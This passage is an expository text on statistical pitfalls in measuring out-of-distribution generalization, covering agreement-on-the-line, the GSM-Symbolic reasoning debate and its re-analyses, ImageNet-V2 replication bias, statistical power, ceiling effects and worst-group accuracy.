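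*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) compared many fine-tuned models and found that ID accuracy was a strong predictor of OOD accuracy on average, though Teney and colleagues note that its plots show a rising line on only some datasets. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) tried to predict the OOD performance of 20 ImageNet models on nine datasets. Predictions based on ID accuracy were right 37% of the time, while those based on the geometry of the models' internal features were right 73% of the time. These tests trained a new final classifier for each dataset, so they measure how useful a model's features are for new tasks, which need not follow the same trend as a finished classifier's accuracy.

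### Agreement as a check without labels

A hospital may have thousands of unlabeled patches and no pathologist to label them. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to check for a linear trend with such data. The agreement of two models is the share of examples on which they give the same answer, whether right or wrong:

$$\text{Agr}(h,h') = \Pr[h(x) = h'(x)]$$

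Baek and colleagues took many pairs of neural networks and measured how often the two networks in each pair made the same prediction, first on ID data and then on OOD data. They rescaled these agreement rates with the probit and fitted a line, as Miller and colleagues had done for accuracy. The table compares the agreement line with the accuracy line for each shift.

| Shift | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement |
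|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.768 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-10 to foggy images | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.870 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 |

Agreement between networks follows a line closely when accuracy does, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and doesn't otherwise. Researchers can therefore train a varied set of networks, plot their agreement on unlabeled data from the new environment and check whether the points form a line. If there is no line, as on Camelyon17, effective robustness is not a meaningful measure for that environment. If there is one, researchers can use it to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. Baek and colleagues report that their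 full method has an average error of at most two points on shifts where the line holds.

Estimates from the agreement line are accurate enough to warn of a large drop, but often too coarse for comparing methods that differ by a point or two. Small differences between the agreement and accuracy lines also matter. On CIFAR-10.2, their slopes differ by more than chance would explain, and at an ID accuracy of 90% the accuracy line predicts 75.7% and the agreement line 80.2%. The slopes also seem to match only for neural networks. Random forests, nearest-neighbor classifiers and linear models lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks on foggy CIFAR-10 images, but their agreement lines have different slopes and intercepts.

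Later tests have been less favorable. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting OOD performance without labels, including agreement, on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most worked well on artificial corruptions such as blur and noise but generally failed on natural shifts. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026), an agreement-based method and one that doesn't compare models scored almost the same on three image benchmarks.

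Measuring how often models agree can't detect a mistake they all make. On one kind of HANS sentence pair, the BERT runs by McCoy and colleagues averaged only 5% accuracy. With two possible answers, two runs disagree only when exactly one of them is right, so two runs at that accuracy agree on at least 90% of the pairs even though each is wrong on 95% of them.

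## Differences caused by how the shifted test set was built

A model's accuracy can drop from ID to OOD because the OOD examples are harder, as with the densely sown wheat fields, and not because of the shift itself. The drop can also come from wrong labels, or from changes to the examples that alter the task. These are biases, so a larger test set only makes the resulting drop more statistically significant.

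### GSM-Symbolic and the argument about reasoning

GSM8K is a public set of grade-school math word problems, and many language models have probably seen some of it in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) chose 100 of its test questions at random and turned each into a template by replacing names and numbers with variables. They generated 50 variants of each template, giving 50 sets of 100 questions. For another version, GSM-NoOp, they added a remark to each question meant not to affect the answer. They tested 25 models, most of them open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows six of them.

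| Model | 100 originals | Variants | Variants with a remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In the full results, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the variants than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that these models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. For the plain variants, their argument has four premises.

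1. A variant requires the same reasoning as its original, since only names and numbers differ.
2. A model that truly reasons therefore solves the variant whenever it solves the original.
3. The tested models score lower on the variants, and their scores differ from one set of 100 to the next.
4. Nothing else about the variants, such as harder arithmetic, explains these differences.

Chance could account for the differences in scores, and the way the templates were built could account for a real drop.

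### Whether the drop exceeds chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to compare the 50 scores on the variant sets with the single score on the originals. Gemma2-9b-it's 50 scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.4, and the drop of 7.9 points is about 19 standard errors. But the test treats the 87.0% on the originals as exact. That score comes from 100 questions and has a standard error of 3.4 points, and adding more variants would not reduce it.

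Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised this objection in their 2025 ICLR Blogposts article. They replaced the t-test with Fisher's exact test, which allows for sampling error in both scores. Three of the 25 models were significantly worse on the variants at the 5% level, and one was significantly better.

Two of those four significant results, for the base versions of Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, may come from errors in the published table. The table lists the same variant score (25.6%) and standard deviation (3.25 points) for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b, although they score 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share a variant score. The base version of Gemma-7b has the largest drop in the table (24.4 points), and the base version of Llama3-8b has the largest gain (13.6 points).

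Ivanova and colleagues also tested for a trend across models. They selected seven models from different families, to reduce the dependence between models, and compared the seven pairs of scores with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 when they used the largest model from each family and 0.078 when they used the smallest. This is weak evidence of a general drop, and the evidence is somewhat weaker still because all seven models answered the same 100 originals. If the originals happened to have easy numbers, every model would appear to do worse on the variants.

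The variation between sets needs no special explanation. Let $p_t$ be a model's accuracy on variants of template $t$, and $\bar p$ the average over the $N$ templates. Each set contains one variant of every template, so if the variants are drawn independently, its score has the variance

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\bar p(1-\bar p) - \text{Var}(p_t)\Big]$$

This variance never exceeds the binomial variance $\bar p(1-\bar p)/N$, and it is smaller when some templates are harder than others. For Gemma2-9b-it, the binomial standard deviation is 4.1 points and the published one is 3.0. The difference implies that the model's accuracy varies across templates with a standard deviation of about 28 points.

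Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that scores varied more between sets when they made the questions longer, and took this as a sign that pattern matching had become harder. Ivanova and colleagues reply that variance rises automatically as accuracy falls toward 50%. This accounts for only part of the increase. When two clauses were added, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 44.8%, which would raise the binomial standard deviation from 3.8 to 5.0 points. The published standard deviation rose from 3.4 to 6.3 points.

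### The reply from the GSM-Symbolic team

Mirzadeh and colleagues answered in an appendix to a later version of their paper. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions that Ivanova and colleagues make, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, it is not useful to describe someone who understands a question as solving it with some probability. Let $o$ be an original question and $x$ a variant that changes only the names. A true reasoner should satisfy

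$$\Pr[x \text{ right} \mid o \text{ right}] = 1, \qquad \Pr[x \text{ right} \mid o \text{ wrong}] = 0$$

Such a reasoner would get the same score on every set, so any variation would count against a model. Gemma2-9b does not meet this standard even when only names change. According to the appendix, real people do slip occasionally, but extremely rarely on questions this simple, especially with scratch paper. The appendix also says the original version should have stated its assumptions more clearly.

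The reply changes the claim from a drop in average accuracy to a lack of perfect consistency. Showing inconsistency requires no significance test, only one variant that the model gets wrong after solving the original. But this evidence cannot distinguish a model that imitates patterns from one that reasons and makes occasional mistakes. A model with a 95% chance of solving each variant would also fail this standard.

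The names-only experiment also gives only weak support to the idea that models depend on the exact wording of GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that when they changed only the names, scores on the original questions were much closer to the middle of the scores on the variants. Most of the drop appeared when the numbers changed, so it matters how the new numbers were chosen.

### A mixed model with template effects

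Each original problem has 50 variants, and Fisher's test does not account for this grouping. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the 25 models and accounted for the grouping by fitting a mixed model to each one's answers. They left out OpenAI's four models and one that their hardware could not run.

A mixed model combines effects that are the same for all questions with effects that vary at random between groups of questions. The one used here predicts the odds of a right answer, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. Odds can be any positive number and their logarithm any number at all, so effects can be added on the logarithmic scale without producing impossible probabilities. For question $i$ from template $t$,

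$$\ln\frac{\Pr[\text{right}]}{\Pr[\text{wrong}]} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v_i + u_t, \qquad u_t \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The variable $v_i$ is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The random intercept $u_t$ raises the predicted chance of a correct answer for every question from an easy template and lowers it for every question from a hard one. Because $u_t$ accounts for template difficulty, $\beta_1$ measures how variants differ from originals of the same template. The odds ratio $e^{\beta_1}$ is the odds of a correct answer on a variant divided by the odds on an original of the same template.

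For Gemma-2-9b, the variant multiplies the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 0.43 (the odds ratio). If the model would solve a template's original question 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1, it would solve the variant 63% of the time, or at odds of 1.72 to 1. If it would solve the original 99% of the time, its chance on the variant falls only to 98%. The average drop of 7.9 points combines large losses on templates of medium difficulty with small losses on very easy and very hard ones.

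Długosz and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, resampling whole templates with all their questions 2,000 times and fitting the model to each resample. The middle 95% of the estimates of $\beta_1$ form the confidence interval, and the p-value is twice the share of estimates on whichever side of zero has fewer of them. Their first method, a single fit with a normal approximation, had sometimes failed to converge and had given significant results for two more models.

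Resampling whole templates also accounts for variants that affect some templates more than others, whereas the formula assumes that they change the log odds equally in every template. If the variants lower a model's accuracy on some templates and not on others, the estimates will differ more between resamples and the interval will be wider.

Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants when tested separately. The last two columns of the table come from a second analysis, explained below, that accounts for the size of the numbers.

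| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | p-value | Odds ratio, number size controlled | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | < 0.001 | 0.31 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.024 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 0.207 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
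| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.030 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.042 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.58 | 0.133 |

After Holm's correction for 20 models, only phi-2's drop remains significant. The base version of Gemma-7b lost only 0.3 points in the new run, compared with the published drop of 24.4 points. Długosz and colleagues suspect that changed model versions or details of the prompt caused such discrepancies, but the repeated entries in the original table could also explain them.

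Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average loss was 5.3 points. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the drop is far less common than the original study implied, which goes too far if it means that the 12 models without a significant drop had no drop. With only 100 originals, a model has to lose about seven points before the result becomes significant, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's loss of 7.1 points was not significant (p = 0.078).

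The published scores are some evidence that an unusually easy set of originals didn't produce this pattern. On average, the 25 models scored only 0.6 points higher on the 100 originals than on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. A modest drop is therefore probably real for many of these models, though there is too little data to establish it for most of them individually.

### Larger numbers in the variants

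Ivanova and colleagues examined the one template that the original paper prints in full. In the GSM8K question it is based on, a child has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. The template picks a total between 100 and 500 and a number of bouncy balls between 85 and 200, so it can never reproduce the original question, and the arithmetic is harder.

To estimate the effect, they measured how accurately two models add numbers of different lengths, then multiplied the probabilities of getting each of the question's three calculations right. With ranges closer to the original numbers, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three right 86.6% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the published ranges. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. But one template is little evidence about the other 99, and accuracy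 on bare sums may differ from accuracy inside a written solution.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic and judged it unimportant. They widened the number ranges slightly so that each template could produce enough variants, and they found more three-digit answers among the variants than in GSM8K. They also checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If each solution contains four equations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, arithmetic alone would limit accuracy to 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic. Arithmetic errors would then explain about 2 of the 7.9 points this model lost.

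Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in all the questions and found that those in the variants tend to be larger. The greatest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic) is 0.12, which means that the share of numbers above a certain size is 12 percentage points higher in the variants. The reported p < 0.001 overstates the evidence because the numbers come from only 100 templates, but no p-value is needed to show that these two particular sets of questions differ.

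They then gave every question a score for the size of its numbers,

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

where the sum runs over all whole numbers written as digits in the question. The original toy question contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, so its score is 5.1. One of its variants contains 71, 47, 30 and 238 and has a score of 7.4. Adding $\gamma$ to the mixed model separates the effect of being a variant from the effect of larger numbers:

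$$\ln\frac{\Pr[\text{right}]}{\Pr[\text{wrong}]} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v_i + \beta_2 \gamma_i + u_t$$

For phi-2, each additional unit of $\gamma$ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.76. The 2.2 extra units in this variant would, on their own, reduce the odds by almost half.

With number size controlled, the variant effect is still significant for four of the eight models before correction, but only for phi-2 afterward. Długosz and colleagues say that number size accounts for the significance of the other four results. Number size explains less of the drops themselves. On the logarithmic scale, controlling for it removes about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini and 40% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but only about a fifth for gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it. For those two, a slightly smaller estimate was enough to move the p-value above 0.05. For gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B, it removes none of the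 effect.

In another experiment, Długosz and colleagues separated arithmetic from the rest of the task more directly. They asked the eight models to write a short Python function, which a computer then ran, so the models no longer had to do the sums. The models had lost an average of 9.2 points with the original prompt. With two code prompts, they gained an average of 0.4 points and lost an average of 1.3 points, respectively. Phi-2, which had lost 20.3 points with the original prompt, gained 3.6 with one code prompt and lost 2.2 with the other.

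This fits the idea that arithmetic caused much of the drop, but the average drop also shrank to between 3 and 4 points with two reworded prompts that did not use code. The drop would be expected to shrink somewhat under any new prompt, because these eight models were chosen for their significant drops with the original one. Długosz and colleagues think that gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, whose accuracy dropped significantly only with the original prompt and which were less sensitive to number size, may have repeated patterns from their training data. The original hypothesis therefore still has some support for particular models, but not as a general conclusion about language models.

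### Remarks that may not be irrelevant

The drops on GSM-NoOp are much larger. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did worse on it than on the original problems, by a statistically significant margin. It is still unclear whether the added remarks are really irrelevant.

In one question, someone buys 10 loaves of sourdough and 10 muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the donation as irrelevant and count \$60 as correct. The models o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items and answered \$39. The word "if" suggests that the donation is a condition of the question, so a careful person might subtract them too. Other examples show clearer errors. When a question asked what school supplies cost now, o1-preview applied a remark about last year's lower prices.

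A March 2026 repetition with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 used newly generated remarks, because the GSM-NoOp questions are not public. With all the remarks included, accuracy again dropped by a large amount. On the 117 of 945 questions whose remark another language model judged clearly irrelevant, accuracy fell by at most two points, and none of the drops could be distinguished from zero. This sample is too small to rule out a loss of several points, and the filter may have kept remarks that were easy to ignore as well as clearly irrelevant. Still, ambiguous remarks probably caused much of the drop.

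The strongest models of 2024 already lost little accuracy when only names and numbers changed, as GPT-4o's scores of 95.0% and 94.9% show. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems, each at increasing strength. The stronger models largely kept their accuracy when format and wording changed, and only GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed when irrelevant context was added. The re-evaluation by Długosz and colleagues covers only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, so it is not evidence about current leading models.

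### ImageNet-V2 and noisy matching

Bias can enter a test set even when its makers try to match it to the old one. Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 in 2019 to test whether image models had become too specialized to the standard ImageNet test photographs. They collected new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and tried to match the difficulty of the originals, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points.

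Recht and colleagues matched the old and new test sets by selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agree that a photograph shows the class it is labeled with. A photograph that every annotator selects is usually easy for models too. The researchers estimated this frequency for each photograph from about ten annotators, then chose new photographs so that their estimates had a similar distribution to those of the old ones.

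Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that this procedure makes the new set harder even if the annotators' errors average out to zero. The new photographs came from a large unfiltered pool in which many are unclear, whereas ImageNet's makers had already removed most unclear ones. If seven of ten annotators select a photograph, the 70% estimate is more likely to be too high by chance if the photograph came from the unfiltered pool than if it came from ImageNet.

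In a simple model, the true frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the Flickr pool and $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ in ImageNet. With $\alpha=\beta=2$, a photograph selected by seven of ten annotators has an expected true frequency of

$$\frac{2+7}{4+10} = 64\% \ \text{ from Flickr}, \qquad \frac{3+7}{5+10} = 67\% \ \text{ from ImageNet}$$

Engstrom and colleagues prove that matching with $n$ annotators per photograph produces a mixture of the two distributions:

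$$P_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,P_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,P_{\text{Flickr}}$$

With ten annotators per photograph, 29% of the new test set is distributed like the unfiltered pool, and with 40 that share falls to 9%. Collecting more photographs would not change the share, because the bias depends on how many annotators see each photograph.

The data used for matching can't reveal the bias, because the matching made the two sets agree on that data. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new judgments, with 40 annotators per photograph. The average selection frequency rose from 71% in the original measurements to 85.2% in the new ones for ImageNet, and from 73% to 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, probably because the new study screened its annotators. ImageNet-V2's average had been about 2 points higher than ImageNet's, but was now 4.5 points lower.

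After they corrected for this difference, about 31% of the original drop remained unexplained (3.6 ± 1.5 of 11.7 ± 1.0 points). Recht and colleagues had already attributed the drop to slightly harder images, so the correction mainly explains why the images were harder despite the matching. It does not show that a real shift caused the remaining 3.6 points, because photographs can differ in ways that selection frequency does not measure.

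One such difference is the number of correct labels per photograph. Many photographs show several kinds of objects, but the standard score accepts only one answer. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models and allowed each as many guesses as a photograph has valid labels. They report that this substantially narrowed the accuracy gap between the two test sets, and conclude that much of the gap comes from the scoring method.

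The number of photographs with several valid labels can't explain much of the drop on its own. Anzaku and colleagues cite an estimate by Shankar and colleagues, based on 1,000 photographs from each set, that 30.0% of ImageNet photographs and 34.4% of ImageNet-V2 photographs have several valid labels. If models are 25 points less accurate on such photographs, the extra 4.4 percentage points lower the score by only about one point. The estimates also depend heavily on the annotators, since *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found several valid labels on 47.9% of ImageNet-V2 photographs. Multiple labels could explain more of the drop if models chose a valid but unlisted label more often on ImageNet-V2 photographs than on ImageNet photographs.

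This explanation may also overlap with that of Engstrom and colleagues. Annotators may be less likely to confirm a label when something else is more prominent in the picture, so the effects of multiple labels and selection frequency cannot simply be added.

Harder photographs in the shifted test set distort the apparent loss of accuracy much more than they distort comparisons between models. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 follows ID accuracy so closely that a model that does better on the original photographs almost always does better on the new ones. Someone can therefore use ImageNet-V2 to choose a model without knowing why accuracy fell, but needs to know why before citing the drop as evidence that models fail on new photographs.

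### Training on the target environment

The comparison that Koh and colleagues prefer, with a model trained on the target environment and scored on the same examples, separates harder examples from the effect of the shift. Let $S$ be the original model and $T$ the target-trained one. The drop then splits into two parts:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(S) - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(S) = \underbrace{\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(S) - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(T)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(T) - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(S)}_{\text{effect of the shift}}$$

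Recipe A's model was 95% accurate in-distribution and 71% accurate at the new hospital. If a model trained on other slides from the new hospital reaches 90% on the same test patches, harder patches account for 5 of the 24 lost points and the shift for 19. If it reaches only 73%, most of the loss comes from harder patches, and making the model more robust could help very little.

This interpretation requires the two models to differ only in where their training data came from. If $T$ has fewer or less varied training examples than $S$, it will score lower than it should, and the test patches will look harder than they are. The training and test patches must also come from different slides, or $T$ will benefit from near-duplicates of test patches in its training data.

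Koh and colleagues ran a small version of this control on Camelyon17. They moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from about 71% to about 83%. Even if accuracy varied by 10 points between runs, ten runs per setting would give this gain a standard error of only 4.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Unfamiliarity with the hospital therefore caused a large part of the drop. Its effect is probably larger than 12 points, since one slide captures only a little of the variation within a hospital. The remaining gap of about 10 points could come from harder patches or from having so little training data from that hospital.

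Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 math problems with an extra clause, drawn from 50 templates that were not in the test, and its accuracy on the test problems improved only slightly. They take this as a sign that more training data won't improve reasoning. One would also expect this result if the longer problems are mainly harder rather than unfamiliar, in which case the lower scores are little evidence of a shift.

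ImageNet-V2 has only ten photographs per class, too few to train a comparable model, so this control would require collecting many more photographs in the same way.

Random errors in the test labels lower the scores of both models, so the control counts them as difficulty. If the new hospital's pathologists draw the line between tumor and healthy tissue in a different place, $T$ will learn their convention from its training labels and $S$ will not. The control then counts the whole disagreement as an effect of the shift, even if $S$ is right by the standard it was trained on. To tell these cases apart, pathologists from both hospitals would have to label some of the same patches without seeing each other's answers.

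## Real differences that the score does not show

A test set can also make two models look alike when one is better. Suppose recipe B had scored 71.2% at the new hospital and recipe A 71.0%. The recipes might be equally good there, or B might be better in a way that these patches don't show. "No significant difference" would correctly describe the result in both cases.

Let $\delta$ be the true difference in the quantity the claim is about. The measured difference between the scores has an expected value $\mu$ and a standard error SE. In a true null result, $\delta$ is zero. In a sensitivity failure, $\delta$ is not zero, but the measured difference is too small to distinguish from zero. This can happen because SE is large, or because $\mu$ is much closer to zero than $\delta$. More test examples reduce SE but do not change $\mu$.

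Two different models almost never have exactly the same true accuracy, so a strict null hypothesis is rarely true. People usually want to know whether $\delta$ is large enough to matter.

### The minimum detectable difference

The power of a design is the probability that it produces a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the measured difference varies normally around $\delta$, and $\delta$ is positive, the power is

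$$\Pr[\text{significant}] \approx \Phi\Big(\frac{\delta}{\text{SE}} - 1.96\Big)$$

The formula leaves out the tiny chance of a significant result in the wrong direction. By convention, researchers aim for a power of 80%. Since $\Phi(0.84)$ is 0.80, this requires $\delta/\text{SE} - 1.96 = 0.84$, and the minimum detectable difference is

$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE} = 2.8\,\text{SE}$$

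If two models have accuracies near 96% and each is tested on its own 300 questions, the standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.96 \times 0.04/300}$, or 1.13 points. The standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so the minimum detectable difference is about 4.5 points. A true drop of 2 points would reach significance only 24% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 1,500 questions per model, or fewer with a paired comparison.

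Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. In this design, a measured difference must exceed 3.1 points to be significant, so a true 2-point drop that reaches significance is overestimated by more than 50%.

The hospital comparison has even less power to detect a difference between recipes. With one run of each and a standard error of 4.4 points, the minimum detectable difference is about 12 points. If B's true lead were 2.5 points, the group would have about a 9% chance of a significant result. Such calculations should start from a difference that would matter in practice, because power computed from the observed difference only restates the p-value.

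### Scores near 100% or near zero

A real difference changes the score less when accuracy is close to 100%. Suppose a change in the test questions halves a model's odds of a right answer. The table shows the result at several starting accuracies, with 300 separate questions before the change and 300 after.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop | Standard error | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
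| 98% | 96.1% | 1.9 points | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 points | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 points | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 points | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Noise also shrinks as accuracy nears 0% or 100%, but more slowly than the drop does. For small changes, the drop is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and the standard error to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the ratio of the drop to the standard error is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. On multiple-choice tests the floor is the guessing rate, so a two-class model at 55% can drop only 5 points before reaching it.

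In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) studied a change whose effect may be hard to see in strong models. They rewrote 900 problems in emotional language without changing the quantities, making six versions of each for emotions such as disgust, fear and joy. One problem asks how far a driver is from home after driving west for 5 hours and east for 8. When the text called the trip disgusting, a small model gave the total distance driven instead. Averaged over the six versions, accuracy fell for all 18 models on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

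Dokme and colleagues report drops of 1 to 3 points for GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3 that were not significant. They attribute this to ceiling effects, since all four models started above 94%, and most above 96%. The table compares them with three other models on 400 GSM8K problems, with the models prompted to reason step by step.

| Model | Original | Emotional | Drop | Reported 95% interval or result |
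|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.5% | 93.2% | 4.3 | 2.8 to 5.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 96.8% | 93.9% | 2.8 | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.8% | 93.7% | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 94.5% | 3.0 | Not significant |
| o3 | 97.5% | 94.6% | 2.9 | Not significant |
| GPT-4o | 97.8% | 95.2% | 2.6 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 1.5 | Not significant |

A ceiling can explain why a drop is small, but not why GPT-5's 3.0-point drop is insignificant when DeepSeek-V3's 2.0-point drop on the same problems is significant. The published intervals imply standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 points. GPT-5's standard error could be larger if it made its errors on different problems in the two conditions, but its drop would still be at least 2.1 standard errors. Only GPT-5.4's result on GSM8K is clearly borderline. The claim that all these drops are insignificant is hard to reconcile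 with the published scores, unless it is based on a different test.

The ceiling better explains the results on MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems, where only 5 of 14 models had significant drops. No model scored above 99.0% on its 300 original problems, and seven scored exactly 99.0% with the step-by-step prompt. Three of the problems may have wrong answer keys or unclear wording, which would put the practical ceiling at 99%.

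Dokme and colleagues also cite a low baseline for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, which fell from 34.0% to 33.4% on GSM8K. But with a plain prompt the same model fell from 35.2% to 29.0%, so its score had room to fall further. Its interval on ARC-Challenge runs from −4.2 to 8.3 points, which suggests too little data.

### Pooling results across models

Four drops in the same direction look like stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on whether the models share their errors. The design effect applies here too, with models in place of patches from one slide. If each of $m$ models' drops has standard error $s$ and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average drop is $s^2/m$ times $1+(m-1)\rho$. With $s = 0.75$ points and four models, the average has a standard error of 0.38 points if the errors are unrelated and 0.59 if their correlation is 0.5. The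 minimum detectable difference falls from 2.1 points for one model to 1.1 or 1.7 for the average of four. Adding more models could not reduce the standard error below $s\sqrt\rho$, because they all answer the same problems, and if an emotional rewrite makes one problem ambiguous, every model may fail on it.

Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation by averaging the drop over models for each problem, then computing the standard error across problems. Counting every model's answer to every rewrite as a separate observation would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Some p-values in *TEMPER* may be too small for this reason. For Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the p-value is 0.002, but the interval from resampling whole problems includes zero.

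The four frontier models lost an average of 2.5 points on GSM8K, which is more than four standard errors even with a correlation of 0.5. This is evidence that emotional wording hurts these models on average, but not that it hurts each of them. For a single model, pooling problems helps more. GPT-5.4's average drop over all 900 problems is about 1.2 points, or about 2.3 standard errors if its results vary from problem to problem as much as DeepSeek-V3's did on GSM8K.

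### Gains and losses that cancel

Average accuracy can stay the same while accuracy on particular groups of examples changes a lot. Suppose 800 of the hospital's patches have a light stain and 200 have a heavy one, and the group tests a new recipe, C.

| | Light stain | Heavy stain | All patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| Recipe C | 75% | 55% | 71% |

C is 3 points more accurate than A on four fifths of the patches and 12 points less accurate on the rest. The expected difference in the overall score is $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 12 = 0$, so the score would not reveal these differences even with a million more patches in the same proportions. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where a model does worst, would reveal the loss, since it is 67% for A and 55% for C.

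*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that a model that relies on features such as image backgrounds or rare words can have high average accuracy but unacceptably low accuracy in some subgroups. The same can happen when the groups are environments. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) report that their training method had about the same average accuracy as the baselines but higher accuracy in the worst environment.

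Worst-group accuracy is noisier than the average because it depends on fewer examples. It is also biased downward, for the same reason that the best of several scores is biased upward. If a model is truly 71% accurate in each of ten groups with 100 patches each, its lowest group score will average about 64%. Researchers can avoid this bias by identifying the worst group on one set of patches and measuring that group's accuracy on another.

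They also need to know the groups. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, find groups automatically by clustering questions on which a model makes similar predictions. They then compute a measure called Harmony. Let $w_i$ be the share of questions in group $i$, $a_i$ the model's accuracy there and $\mu$ its overall accuracy. Each of the $k$ groups gets a weight

$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\left(-\Big(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\Big)^2\right), \qquad \text{Harmony} = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

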